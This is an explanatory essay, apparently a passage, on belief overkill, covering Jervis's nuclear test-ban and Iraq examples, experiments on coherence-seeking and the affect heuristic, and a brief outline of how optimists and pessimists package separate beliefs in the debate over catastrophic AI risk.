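# Belief overkill and one-sided argument packages in AI risk debates

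## What belief overkill is and where the idea comes from

Belief overkill is the tendency of people who favour a conclusion to bring all their beliefs into line with it, more than logic or evidence justifies. Someone who supports a policy for its effect on public health may come to think that it is also cheap and good for national defence, even though the health effect makes neither more likely. The idea began in the study of foreign policy, and psychologists later applied it to voters. It is relevant to any dispute in which two sides disagree about nearly everything, as they often seem to about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe.

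The American political scientist Robert Jervis described the pattern in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), using the Cold War debate over a nuclear test ban as his example. People who favoured the ban believed that testing was a serious medical danger, would not bring major improvements in weapons, and was a source of international tension. People who opposed it usually took the opposite view on all three. The psychologist Jonathan Baron (2009), in *Belief-Overkill in Political Judgments*, quotes Jervis's complaint that "neither logic nor experience indicates that there should be any such relationship". The amount of radioactive strontium that ends up in children's bones depends on chemistry and diet, while engineering determines whether a test yields a better warhead. Someone who looked into each question separately could easily have decided that tests were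 dangerous but improved weapons, or that they were harmless but had no military value.

A *consideration* is a single claim that counts for or against a conclusion or a policy. For example, "fallout causes leukaemia" is a consideration in favour of a nuclear test ban. A *counterconsideration* counts against the conclusion a person holds, as "without tests our warheads will fall behind" does for a supporter of the ban. Considerations are *independent* when learning which side one supports gives no evidence about which side another supports. News that fallout is worse than expected, for instance, does not change the odds of a warhead breakthrough. A *one-sided package* is a set of claims on separate questions that all support the same conclusion, such as the belief that tests are dangerous, militarily useless and provocative.

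Readers can identify a one-sided package from a person's writing. Belief overkill is a claim about how the person came to hold that package, which is much harder to establish because a one-sided package can have other origins.

### Rational and irrational consistency

Jervis distinguished rational from irrational consistency among beliefs. According to *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, Matt Domsalla's study notes on Jervis's book, consistency is rational when it follows from well-grounded beliefs about how far the things in question really go together. For example, it is reasonable to expect two of one's friends to like each other, since friends often have tastes in common. It is also reasonable to accept an odd-sounding report from a respected source and reject the same report from a poor one. A person who does this will have attitudes to sources that match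 his attitudes to their messages, but he will not have made a mistake.

Irrational consistency is agreement among a person's beliefs beyond what good reasons can explain. In one of Jervis's examples, people tend to think that the countries they like pursue aims they favour and oppose the countries they dislike. This is partly true, since states often become allies because they share aims. But people expect it more than the facts support, and then fail to notice when a friendly state does something harmful or an enemy makes a useful proposal.

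The test-ban case is an example of avoiding value trade-offs, a kind of irrational consistency that Jervis discussed at length. A value trade-off arises when getting more of one thing a person cares about means giving up some of another. Jervis observed that people who disagree about how valuable a goal is usually also disagree about how likely it is to be achieved and how much would have to be given up for it, even though a goal can be both admirable and hopeless. He found the same habit among writers on American foreign policy. "Realists" wanted to rely heavily on military power and "idealists" did not, yet each group held that its own policy served both the national interest and international morality. Neither would admit that ideals and self-interest might conflict.

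Jervis thought the habit did practical harm. A leader who believes that a policy is better than the alternatives in every respect will react slowly to evidence that it is failing in one, because it still seems best in the others. Knowing the policy's drawbacks gives a leader a reason to keep looking at the alternatives.

Jervis's view of what causes belief overkill changed over the years. The psychology he drew on in 1976 largely left emotion out of its account of human thought, and he did the same. He later wrote in *Psychology and Security* that he had tried to "shoehorn" the need to avoid painful trade-offs into purely cognitive terms, and that he had come to see a much larger role for emotion. Jervis (2010) retold the test-ban story with this in mind in *Why Intelligence Fails*. In this slightly different version, supporters believe that atmospheric testing is a major health hazard, that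 a ban would be good for American security, and that inspectors could verify it. Jervis gives two motives for holding these three beliefs together.

One motive is political. A policy attracts the most support when it appears to meet many goals with few drawbacks, and supporters of the ban would have weakened their case by saying that it would save innocent lives but significantly harm national security. The other motive is psychological, since, as Jervis remarks, "Decision makers have to sleep at night, after all." People who cared most about public health did not like to think that their recommendation would harm their country. Those who thought a ban would put the United States at a disadvantage came to believe that testing was no health hazard, since otherwise they would have been accepting hundreds of thousands of deaths for the sake of security.

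Strictly speaking, belief overkill covers only the psychological case. An advocate who leaves out a consideration against their position to win votes may still weigh it properly in private. The published argument looks the same either way, so a pamphlet or speech is weak evidence of what its author believes. Jervis thinks, plausibly, that both motives are usually present and that leaders end up persuading themselves along with the public.

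In *Psychology and Security*, he recalls that as a young Democrat in the Eisenhower years he shared his party's complaints that the administration was missing chances to negotiate with Moscow and neglecting American military strength. He now finds both claims questionable and wonders whether he simply wanted as many reasons as possible to criticise Republicans.

### The case for war in Iraq

Jervis's fullest later application of the idea is to the American decision to invade Iraq in 2003. The Bush administration argued that Saddam Hussein was a great menace and that overthrowing him was a great opportunity. It claimed that he was hard to deter, had active programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, and had ties to terrorists who might receive those weapons. It also claimed that the war would be cheap and reconstruction easy, and that a decent government in Baghdad would then push its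 neighbours towards democracy and help to settle the Arab-Israeli dispute.

Jervis thought the important thing was how convenient it was to believe all of this at once, whatever the merits of each part, when there was "no reason to expect the world to be arranged so neatly". Saddam might have been a threat even if removing him offered no opportunity, and he might have been close to acquiring major weapons without having any dealings with al-Qaeda.

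This is a better case than the test ban for two reasons. The first is that Vice President Cheney changed his mind. He had recognised in earlier years that removing Saddam could throw Iraq into chaos, but in Jervis's telling he convinced himself before the war that it would not. A growing sense of threat might justify being more willing to risk chaos, but it was no reason to think chaos less likely.

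The American intelligence agencies offer a comparison, because they worked from much the same information as the White House but did not have to defend a decision to go to war. Their beliefs did not all favour war. Most of their analysts thought that Saddam had active weapons programmes, but they also denied that he was collaborating with al-Qaeda, doubted that he would give such weapons to terrorists, and gave a gloomy forecast of what would follow an invasion. In *The mother of all post-mortems*, a review of the British inquiry into the war, Jervis (2017) found the same division in London. Intelligence officials there also thought the terrorist ties minimal and a post-Saddam Iraq very hard to govern, but their doubts did not affect the decision-makers. He judged that policymakers and intelligence officials in each government differed more from each other than from their counterparts in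 the other government. That is what one would expect if having to defend the policy brought policymakers' beliefs into line with it, although policymakers and analysts also differ in other ways, including training and the penalties they face for error.

The agencies' mixed beliefs did not guarantee accuracy. They were wrong about the weapons, but right on the two points where the administration most wanted a different answer.

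Survey figures on the American public support the idea of belief overkill less strongly than they seem to. Reason's *Fact Checking* describes a study of three false beliefs: that American forces had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, that investigators had found evidence of close cooperation between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and that world opinion favoured the war. Support for the war was 86 per cent among people who held all three beliefs, 78 per cent among those who held two, 53 per cent among those who held one and 23 per cent among those who held none. Supporters may have adopted the beliefs to suit their position. But someone who sincerely thought that troops had found the weapons had a good reason to support the war, and a misleading news channel could have supplied all three errors together. These figures cannot separate the explanations, which is why the experimental work on belief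 overkill matters.

Jervis found milder versions of the pattern in other administrations. The Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations both wanted a test-ban agreement and disliked analyses indicating that it would be hard to verify. Clinton's officials, committed to restoring Haiti's ousted president Jean-Bertrand Aristide, resisted intelligence that described him as unstable. The CIA advised Lyndon Johnson that other countries would not fall to communism even if Vietnam did. He might have welcomed this advice if he had not justified his Vietnam policy by assuming the opposite.

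Jervis also did not think that a badly supported package always leads to a bad decision. In the spring of 1940, Churchill argued against peace with Germany partly by claiming that the German economy was overstretched and that bombing and guerrilla warfare could break it. Jervis calls this "a complete fantasy" but thinks Britain was fortunate that Churchill prevailed.

### How well the test-ban example holds up

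The example depends on the claim that the three test-ban questions were unconnected, so that claim is worth checking. There is good evidence that people's views of fallout did follow their views of policy. *The Biological Hazards of Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1957), a report by the Federation of American Scientists' committee on radiation hazards, described this pattern nineteen years before Jervis's book. People who thought testing valuable to national security were likely to present the fallout data so as to suggest that the hazard was "negligible", while those who thought an agreement to stop testing would reduce international tension were likely to present the same data as "alarming".

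The committee found little disagreement about the basic measurements and showed how they could support either word. Strontium-90 is a fission product that the body handles much like calcium. If testing continued at the current rate, with about ten megatons of fission yield a year, the average dose to human bone from strontium-90 would rise to about half the natural background level. That is roughly what the walls of a brick house add, and about one two-thousandth of the smallest dose then known to have accompanied a case of bone cancer. These comparisons make the hazard sound trivial, but if small doses cause cancer in proportion to their size, the level expected by 2000 would kill about 5,000 people a year worldwide. The committee warned that the true number might be several times larger or smaller, and some scientists believed that radiation below a certain threshold did no harm.

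It concluded that "negligible" and "alarming" were both oversimplifications. It said that fallout deserved moderate weight and that governments would have to decide about testing mainly on other grounds.

These figures complicate Jervis's example, because "a serious medical danger" is partly a description of the facts and partly a judgement of how much they matter. Someone who believes that tests help prevent a nuclear war may call 5,000 deaths a year small compared with what is at stake. That is not irrational, as long as they would still give the number when asked. The error begins when they go from thinking the harm is small compared with a war to thinking the tests are harmless.

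A general view of the Soviet Union could also have linked two of the three beliefs. If Soviet leaders were hostile by conviction, American tests were not the source of the tension, and any lead in weapons was worth having. If they were mainly afraid, each test added to their fear, and a better warhead added little safety. Soviet intentions would then be a *common cause*, a single fact that influences several considerations and so makes them tend to point the same way. The link is real but loose, because Soviet intentions affect how much a better warhead is worth, while the belief Jervis reported was that testing would not produce major improvements, which was a question for engineers. Supporters of a ban sometimes treated these claims as one. In a later statement published by the Federation of American Scientists, advocates of a test-ban treaty argued that existing warheads were sufficient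 and that the United States did not need new ones for deterrence, which leaves open what further tests might have achieved.

Distrust of the government could rationally affect all three beliefs. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American nuclear weapons development, also assured the public that the tests were safe. According to the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), the commission learned of the risks of fallout and local hot spots with the first atomic test, and for most of the years of testing in Nevada it knew that drinking contaminated milk was dangerous. American children received an estimated average thyroid dose of 6 to 14 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation), and those in the 24 worst-affected counties received between 27 and 112 rad. A citizen who suspected that the commission knew of these dangers had reason to doubt what it said about the military value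 of testing as well. The same distrust could extend to claims about Soviet behaviour if much of what the citizen knew about it also came from Washington.

This is the best defence of the uniform packages, but distrust has limits as a justification. Suppose an agency would announce "no danger" whether or not there was any. The announcement is then equally probable in either case, so its likelihood ratio (the ratio of those two probabilities, which measures how far evidence should move an estimate) is one, and a listener should keep his earlier estimate. Distrust is therefore a reason to disregard the reassurance, but concluding that tests are dangerous requires independent evidence about radiation, and concluding that they are militarily useless requires different evidence again. Distrust also does little to explain the people the Federation's committee described, who chose opposite words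 for measurements that were largely agreed on.

Recruitment may also account for some of the uniformity. People who already believed that tests were dangerous, useless and provocative had a strong reason to join the campaign against them, while people with mixed beliefs had less reason to join either side. The campaigners would then look more uniform than the public even if nobody had changed their beliefs. In 2010, Jervis made the stronger claim that people who started out worried about security *came to* believe that fallout was harmless. Showing that requires evidence of beliefs changing over time, as with Cheney's forecast for Iraq.

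The remaining charge is narrower than Jervis's original statement but still substantial. Beliefs about tension with the Soviet Union and about the value of new weapons could reasonably go together. The belief about health is hard to connect to them, because a person's view of the Soviet Union has no bearing on how strontium behaves in bone. Uncertainty about the harm made it easier for people to fit this belief to their other views. Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*, an account of the people who lived downwind of the tests, points out that cancers take years to appear, so those who thought testing was imperative could play down the damage in the meantime.

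People could avoid the error and still favour testing. When President Kennedy announced new American tests in 1962, he said he found it "deeply regrettable" that even one more person's health might be at risk, according to Time's *The Atom*. Politics may have prompted the remark, since he knew that the world was worried about fallout, but he still acknowledged that tests he had decided were necessary might harm people's health.

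Later events separated the questions in a way neither package had allowed for. The limited treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, the total volume of testing then went up, and engineers learned to do underground almost everything that scientists had once thought possible only in the open air. They perfected missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads, and missile defences. So testing did bring major improvements in weapons, although supporters of the ban had believed it would not. The treaty dealt with most of the fallout without preventing those improvements, despite opponents' fears.

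### Confirmation bias, the halo effect and cognitive dissonance

Belief overkill overlaps with several better-known ideas in psychology, including confirmation bias, the habit of seeking out evidence for what one already believes or reading it too favourably. Confirmation bias can affect a single question that has no bearing on policy. For example, a doctor who has settled on a diagnosis may overlook a symptom that does not fit. Belief overkill requires at least two questions, and is an unwarranted agreement between a person's answers to them. The two often occur together. An official who wants to keep testing nuclear weapons may read only the reassuring studies of fallout, which brings his view of the health risks into line with his view of defence.

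The halo effect is the tendency for a general impression of a person or thing to influence judgements of its separate qualities, as when an interviewer who finds a candidate charming also rates her as more honest and competent. In both the halo effect and belief overkill, judgements that ought to vary separately move together. The halo effect comes from liking or disliking the thing itself, whereas belief overkill comes from wanting to see a conclusion or choice well supported. The boundary is not sharp, and Jervis's remark about friendly countries could be an example of either.

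Cognitive dissonance theory, which the psychologist Leon Festinger developed in the 1950s, holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs clash with one another or with what they have done, and that this discomfort motivates them to change their beliefs. Jervis devoted a chapter to the theory in 1976. Its most distinctive prediction is that after making a choice, people come to rate the option they took more highly and the option they rejected less highly, especially when the rejected option was attractive and the choice mattered. Dissonance is one possible explanation of belief overkill, but not the only one, and beliefs can start to align before a person has decided anything, as soon as they begin to lean one way. Baron treats belief overkill as closely related to dissonance and as an instance of "myside bias", his term for the general tendency to favour one's own side in gathering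 and judging reasons.

### The debate over AI risk

Researchers, company executives, politicians and members of the public disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, by which they usually mean human extinction, a permanent loss of human control over events, or destruction on a comparable scale. AI risk optimists think such an outcome is unlikely, while AI risk pessimists think it is likely, or at least a serious danger. The labels refer only to this estimate. A pessimist may expect AI to cure most diseases if the catastrophe does not happen, and an optimist may dislike AI because of its effects on jobs or schools. Surveys draw the line between the two groups in different places, so the same person can count as a pessimist in one survey but not in another.

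The overall estimate depends on several separate questions. People disagree about how capable AI will become and how soon, whether its developers will be able to control systems more capable than themselves, and whether companies and governments will recognise the dangers and respond in time. They also disagree about how much harm delay would do, by postponing medical advances or losing ground to less careful rivals, though this matters mostly for deciding what to do, not for predicting what will happen. A typical pessimist's package has very capable systems arriving soon, control proving difficult, institutions failing and delay doing little harm, while a typical optimist's package reverses each answer. Some of these answers do bear on one another, since rapid progress leaves less time to solve the control problem and for governments to act. But at least one connection weakens the pessimist's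 case for delay. More capable AI could do more good, so a pessimist who expects very powerful systems within a few years has some reason to think that a pause would forgo large benefits.

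## How beliefs fall into line with a conclusion: the experiments

Real policy debates rarely show whether people changed one belief to suit another or held both from the start. Experimenters can test this by measuring a person's view of the same consideration more than once, in settings where it supports different conclusions. If the view changes although the person has learned nothing relevant to it, the conclusion is the likely reason. Psychologists have tried this with judgments about election candidates, a lawsuit, the death penalty and hazardous technologies.

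### Baron's imaginary candidates

Baron ran the most direct test of belief overkill. Shortly after the 2004 American election, he paid 171 people $4 each to complete a web questionnaire. Each of its 36 pages described two imaginary candidates for national office who differed on one moral issue, such as abortion, stem-cell research or the teaching of creationism, and one non-moral issue, such as health insurance, inheritance tax or fuel-efficiency standards. There were six issues of each kind, and the pages covered every pairing. One candidate always took the conservative side on the moral issue and the liberal side on the non-moral one, and the opponent did the reverse.

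On one page, for example, the first candidate wanted a constitutional amendment defining marriage as between a man and a woman, and higher income taxes on high earners. The second candidate opposed both. Subjects used five-point scales to say which candidate they preferred and then which candidate each issue favoured. A conventional Republican who supports the amendment and dislikes the tax should answer that marriage favours the first candidate and tax favours the second. If she prefers the first candidate overall, belief overkill would lead her to say that tax counts only slightly against him, or even that it counts for him.

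Baron measured a subject's view of each issue from the five other pages on which it appeared, and used that to predict her judgement of the issue paired with it. For example, he used her answers about the marriage amendment on the pages where it appeared beside issues such as health insurance or fuel standards to predict her answer about income tax on the page where marriage and tax appeared together. He did not just test whether the two judgements on each page agreed more than they should, because people working through a long questionnaire may simply give the same answer twice in a row.

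The results fit the predictions, but the effects were small. For each extra point by which the moral issue favoured a candidate, subjects rated the non-moral issue 0.094 points more favourable to the same candidate. In the other direction the effect was 0.011 points, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.0507). Baron drew no conclusion from the difference between the two effects because he had not matched the issues for importance.

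In fewer than 6 per cent of judgements, subjects reversed themselves, counting a position in favour of one candidate when they had counted it against others. When a subject strongly favoured a candidate, 83 per cent of the reversals helped that candidate. Such reversals made up only 3 per cent of all cases, but random slips should have hurt the favourite about as often as they helped.

Baron's method does not fully solve the problem of repeated answers. A subject might give her honest view of the marriage amendment and then click the same answer for income tax to save time. Her answers about marriage on other pages would still predict her careless answer about tax, because her view of marriage stays the same throughout. The same habit would also produce reversals that help the candidate she prefers. Baron found that faster subjects were more inclined to give matching judgements, so haste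 may account for part of the already small effect.

The experiment has one clear advantage over the historical cases, which is that its subjects had no political reason to hide the faults of an imaginary candidate. The test ban supporters Jervis described did have a political reason to hide the drawbacks of their policy. If the subjects did adjust their judgements, they probably did so for their own comfort.

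Baron also calculated a *conflict score* for each subject, the proportion of pages on which the subject judged that the two issues favoured different candidates. Since each candidate combined a conservative position with a liberal one, someone who agreed with either party on everything would have seen a conflict on all 36 pages. The average score was 0.33, or about 12 pages. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.27. A quarter of the subjects scored 0.07 or less (at most two or three pages), and another quarter scored 0.56 or more (at least 20 pages).

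A low conflict score does not by itself show bias. A voter who opposes abortion and wants to tax the rich would find, without any bias, that both issues favour the same candidate, and Baron notes that sympathy for the vulnerable could lead someone to hold both views. A subject who does not care about one of the issues will not report a conflict either. Baron did find that subjects with lower scores showed more belief overkill, and the relationship was clear once he allowed for how fast they worked. The relationship is partly built in, because bringing one judgement into line with another removes a conflict.

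### Voters in 1972 and 2004

Baron suspected that real voters had done something similar. After the Supreme Court effectively legalised abortion in 1973, the Republican Party became steadily more opposed to it. The party also still opposed high taxes and government programmes, as it had before. He thought that people who joined the party because of abortion then adopted its economic views. To check, he compared answers given by 2,705 people in 1972 and 1,212 in 2004 to the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of voters. The table gives correlations, which run from -1 to 1. A positive figure means that people who gave the conservative answer to one question, or identified as Republicans, tended to give the conservative answer to the other.

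| Pair of answers | 1972 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion and party | -0.050 | 0.192 |
| Abortion and government responsibility for jobs | -0.025 | 0.119 |
| Abortion and government health insurance | 0.063 | 0.101 |
| Jobs and party | 0.206 | 0.463 |
| Health insurance and party | 0.195 | 0.374 |
| Jobs and health insurance | 0.331 | 0.497 |

The change in the first row could have happened without anyone changing their mind about abortion or the economy. As the parties' positions on abortion became clearer, opponents of abortion could have moved to the Republicans and supporters to the Democrats. This process, known as party sorting, would raise the correlation between views on abortion and party.

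The second row is better evidence for Baron's suggestion. Switching parties does not affect how a person's view on abortion relates to their view on jobs, so sorting alone could not have raised that correlation across the whole population. But the surveys were 32 years apart, and many of the voters were different people. Those who grew up when the parties disagreed about both questions may have learned both answers together, and others may have been following politicians they trusted. The wording of some questions also changed. The correlation between the two economic questions rose as well, which suggests that political opinions were becoming more closely linked in general. Separating these explanations would require a survey that followed the same voters over time.

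### A libel case

An experiment with an invented lawsuit gives much clearer evidence of beliefs shifting together. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) asked students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to act as judges. A software company called Quest was suing a shareholder, Jack Smith, who had posted a negative message about its prospects on an electronic bulletin board for investors. After the message appeared, Quest's share price had plummeted and the company had gone bankrupt.

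The two sides disagreed on six points. Three were factual: whether the message was well founded, whether the company was ruined by the message or by bad management, and whether Smith had acted out of spite. The other three were whether he had broken a company regulation, whether society should regulate speech on the Internet, and whether the Internet was more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it does not.

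Before the students heard about the case, they rated each point in a questionnaire about unrelated companies and general policy. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the same points again. The main analysis covered 48 students, of whom 26 found for Quest and 22 for Smith. Despite this nearly even split, three-quarters of them rated their confidence in the verdict at one of the top two levels on a five-point scale.

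Their ratings had moved towards their verdicts. On a scale from -5 (entirely on Smith's side) to 5 (entirely on Quest's), the students who later found for Quest averaged 0.37 at first, and those who later found for Smith averaged -0.20. Afterwards the averages were 1.42 and -1.56. Holyoak and Simon also calculated the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict. Only two were significantly positive at the start, but 20 were at the end.

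Some of this new agreement was reasonable. If Smith's message was true, bad management was more likely to have ruined Quest. The students had no reason to link those questions at first, when each was about a different company. But the correlation between believing that Smith's message was unfounded and believing that the Internet is like a newspaper also rose, from 0.10 to 0.39, although the accuracy of one shareholder's message has no bearing on whether the Internet is like a newspaper.

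Half of these students also rated the points a third time, after reading the case but before giving a verdict. Holyoak and Simon had told them to wait for a ruling from another judge, which never came. Almost all of the shift had already happened by then, so the students were not simply justifying a verdict they had given. But they had just stated which side they were leaning towards, and they may have been justifying that. The leaning was not a firm commitment, since six of the 30 students in this version changed sides before the end. Holyoak and Simon left those six out of the main analysis.

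In a later experiment with 64 students, Holyoak and Simon varied a single fact. Half the students read that Smith had a history of constructive criticism of companies he invested in, and half that he had a history of harming and libelling them. Quest won 28 per cent of the verdicts in the first group and 78 per cent in the second. Opinions on the other points also shifted. The average rating across all points except Smith's motive moved from 0.01 to -0.71 in the first group and from -0.27 to 0.93 in the second.

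This makes it harder to argue that the students simply held different opinions from the start. But a judge may reasonably suspect that a man with a record of libel has posted another unfounded message. Smith's character has no such bearing on whether society should regulate online speech or whether the Internet resembles a newspaper. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant on either of those points alone. Holyoak and Simon tested statistical models in which Smith's record directly affected his credibility on several points, and these fitted the data less well than a model in which the effect spread through the verdict. That supports their explanation, though the evidence is weakest on the two points where a shift would have been hardest to justify.

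### Moral views and factual beliefs

In 2015 Nebraska's legislature banned the death penalty over its governor's veto. Supporters of the ban argued that executions were wrong and did not deter crime, while the governor argued that they were consistent with Catholic teaching and good for public safety. *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, uses the dispute as an example of two sides that each believed both morality and the facts supported their position, even though whether a punishment is right does not determine whether it works.

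Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma*, looked for this pattern by surveying more than 1,500 people about capital punishment, embryonic stem-cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching high-school students about condoms. Respondents first judged whether each policy was right or wrong regardless of its consequences, for instance whether the death penalty is wrong even if it prevents violent crime. They then estimated the policy's costs and benefits, including how well executions deter crime and how often courts convict innocent people. On all four issues, the more immoral people thought a policy was, the less good and the more harm they expected from it. The link was stronger among conservatives, people with strong moral convictions and people who thought they knew a lot about the issue.

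The same pattern appeared in people's answers about whether to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill several people. Respondents who thought pushing him was wrong also thought his body was less likely to stop the trolley and expected him to suffer more pain.

The survey results could have an innocent explanation. People may think the death penalty wrong because they believe it does not work, even when asked to set that aside. Liu and Ditto therefore tried to change people's moral views directly. Participants gave their opinions on capital punishment before and after reading an essay that argued either that it is inherently moral or that it is inherently immoral. Neither essay mentioned deterrence, wrongful executions or any other consequence. The essays changed readers' moral views, and their factual beliefs shifted to match. People who came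 to see the death penalty as more immoral also became more likely to think that it would kill innocent people and less likely to think that it prevented crime.

Readers of the essay against executions might have guessed that its author also thought executions were useless, and deferred to that supposed opinion. That seems unlikely, and the experiment is good evidence that a change in someone's moral views can change their answer to a factual question.

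Other people can help keep a person's moral and factual beliefs in agreement. In *What Is Right Is Right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto explain the factual disagreements between American conservatives and liberals in three stages. People come to see an issue as a moral one, then they construct factual-sounding justifications for their view, and then other people reinforce those beliefs. Baron's election figures may partly reflect this social reinforcement.

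### Risk and benefit

People tend to think that risky technologies bring few benefits and that beneficial ones carry little risk. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues point out in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000) that the true relationship is probably the opposite, because useful activities may be safe or dangerous, but societies tend to ban activities that are both dangerous and useless. Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found in 1994 that people tended to rate an activity's risks as low and its benefits as high if they liked it, and did the reverse if they disliked it.

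Finucane and her colleagues proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of an activity by consulting a single good or bad feeling about it, a shortcut they called the *affect heuristic*. If so, people should rely on that feeling more when they have little time to think. The researchers asked 54 Australian psychology students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants, and gave about half of them only 5.2 seconds per rating. They then calculated the correlation between risk and benefit in each student's ratings, leaving out two extreme items, cigarettes and solar power. The correlation averaged -0.45 among the hurried students and -0.33 among the rest, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The difference was much larger for alcoholic drinks. Hurried students who rated drinking as riskier tended to rate it as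 less beneficial (a correlation of -0.71), while the other students' ratings showed almost no relationship (0.07).

A second experiment, with more than 200 students in Oregon, tested cause and effect. Each student rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short passage about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. One passage described the nuclear industry's good safety record without mentioning any benefits. Students who read it lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, as intended, but they also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02.

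In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated this second experiment in a preregistered study of 1,552 people, half of them American and half British. Most of the original result held up. When people read that a technology was very risky, their ratings of its benefits fell by an average of 1.01 points, and when they read that the risk was low, those ratings rose by 0.74. Reading about large benefits reduced the perceived risk by 0.62. The exception was reading about small benefits, which should have made the technologies seem riskier but left ratings of risk almost unchanged (they fell by 0.14). Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may have some sense that useless technologies are in fact seldom very dangerous.

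The replication confirms that information about one attribute can change judgements of the other, but it doesn't show that feeling is the reason. Finucane and colleagues had raised the possibility that people asked about the benefits of nuclear power answer with its *net* benefit, after subtracting the risks. They designed both experiments to count against this explanation, but someone who rates net benefit would also rate nuclear power as more beneficial after learning that it is safe, as the Oregon students did. Efendic and colleagues add that people may understand "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". If either explanation is right, part of the apparent bias would be a misunderstanding of the question.

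### What could cause the shift

Baron regards belief overkill as a form of self-deception and gives an example of how it might work. A voter who opposes abortion finds that the candidate who agrees with her also wants to raise taxes, which she opposes. She dislikes the mismatch, so she looks for reasons to raise taxes and finds some. She then treats those reasons as if she had found them through an unbiased search, and concludes that the tax increase is a point in the candidate's favour.

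Looking for arguments on one side can be reasonable, as it is for lawyers. The voter's mistake is that she does not discount what she finds. Because there are arguments for almost any tax increase, she would probably have found some whether this one was wise or foolish, so finding them should hardly have changed her mind.

None of these experiments recorded anyone searching for reasons in this way. Such a search is also unlikely to explain all of the shift in the libel case, where the students had both sides' arguments in front of them. But Holyoak and Simon did find that students remembered their starting positions as closer to their verdicts than they had been. That would make discounting harder, because people who believe they always held their present opinion will see nothing to correct. At the end of the experiment that varied Smith's character, Holyoak and Simon asked students to reproduce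 the ratings they had given about half an hour earlier. Those who had found for Quest remembered an average starting position of 0.16, when it had been -0.10. Those who had found for Smith remembered -0.81, when it had been -0.34.

Holyoak and Simon explain the shift as a search for coherence, meaning a set of beliefs that support one another. They picture the arguments and the two possible verdicts as a network in which each item strengthens those that fit with it and weakens its rivals. An argument strengthens a verdict, which strengthens the argument in return, so a slight leaning can grow into a firm position.

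They used a computer simulation of a single judge to show how this could happen. The judge began with weak, mixed opinions and a slightly stronger dislike of Internet regulation, which gave Smith's side a small advantage. As the verdict for Smith gained strength, it strengthened the other arguments on his side and weakened Quest's, which strengthened the verdict further. The judge ended up accepting all of Smith's arguments and rejecting all of Quest's. The real students had a similar starting point, since their opinion on regulating the Internet was the only one of ten initial answers that significantly predicted their verdict in the first experiment. The simulation shows that this process is possible, but other processes could produce the same results.

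Most of the shift in the libel case came before the verdict. Coherence-seeking accounts well for this timing, whereas Festinger held that people bring their beliefs into line after they have made a decision. Liu and colleagues apply coherence-seeking to morality, arguing that gut moral reactions are hard to change, so people who feel a conflict between what is right and what works will usually adjust their beliefs about what works. In *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, Simon and Read (2023) treat coherence-seeking as a general explanation of biased reasoning.

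The affect heuristic is a simpler explanation, because it does not require people to compare their beliefs. They answer each question about nuclear power based on the same overall feeling about it. The time-pressure experiment tests this explanation most directly and gives it modest support. The explanation is less convincing for the first version of the libel case, in which students had little reason to like or dislike either party before they weighed the arguments. It could explain more of the later version, in which half the students had just read that Smith made a habit of harming companies.

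Baron's results are compatible with all of these mechanisms, and he did not try to distinguish between them. His subjects might have looked for reasons to excuse a candidate's position, adjusted their judgements to fit together, or let their liking for the candidate affect their view of everything about him.

### How large the effect is

The average effect Baron found is small. A subject who switched from thinking that the moral issue strongly favoured one candidate to thinking that it strongly favoured the other would change her judgement of the non-moral issue by less than 0.4 of a point on a five-point scale according to the larger of his two coefficients, and by about 0.04 according to the smaller.

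The shifts in the libel case were much larger, with the gap between the two groups of students growing from 0.57 to 2.98 on an eleven-point scale. This probably has a lot to do with how firm people's opinions were beforehand. Most American adults already know what they think about abortion and taxes, and Baron suggests that some of his subjects held views too strong for the effect to change. Holyoak and Simon chose an unfamiliar dispute in an unsettled area of law and made the arguments as balanced as they could. Belief overkill may therefore matter most when the evidence is ambiguous and people have few settled opinions, as is often true of forecasts about a new technology.

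Averages also hide how much people differ. The original version of the risk and benefit experiment produced a correlation of -0.75, and the two samples in the replication produced -0.87 and -0.84. Each of these large correlations comes from only 12 points, one for every combination of passage and technology, with the differences between individuals averaged out. Among individual students, Finucane and colleagues found that the passages changed the intended rating in the intended direction only half the time. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45 per cent of the time, stayed the same 31 per cent of the time and moved the opposite way 23 per cent of the time.

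Many of Baron's subjects showed no belief overkill. He thinks people vary in how well they tolerate conflicting considerations, and that education might change this. Some may believe that good thinkers are always sure of themselves, or that an argument persuades best when all its points favor the same side. Baron voted for the Democratic presidential candidate in both 2000 and 2004, though he preferred the Republican position on free trade, school vouchers and limits on legal liability.

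## Why policy debates should not appear one-sided

The experiments show beliefs moving towards a favoured conclusion, but not how mixed a careful person's beliefs should be. In *Policy Debates Should Not Appear One-Sided*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argued that this depends on the kind of question. Most of the good evidence should favour one answer to a *question of fact*, which is about what is or will be the case, such as whether life on Earth arose by natural selection. But an honest person should expect to find considerations on both sides of a *question of policy*, which is about what people should do, such as whether to legalise a drug.

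Yudkowsky is a founder of the rationalist community, a loose network of people who study probability and bias in the hope of reasoning better. He is also one of the best-known AI risk pessimists, though the essay is not about AI.

### Shops for banned products

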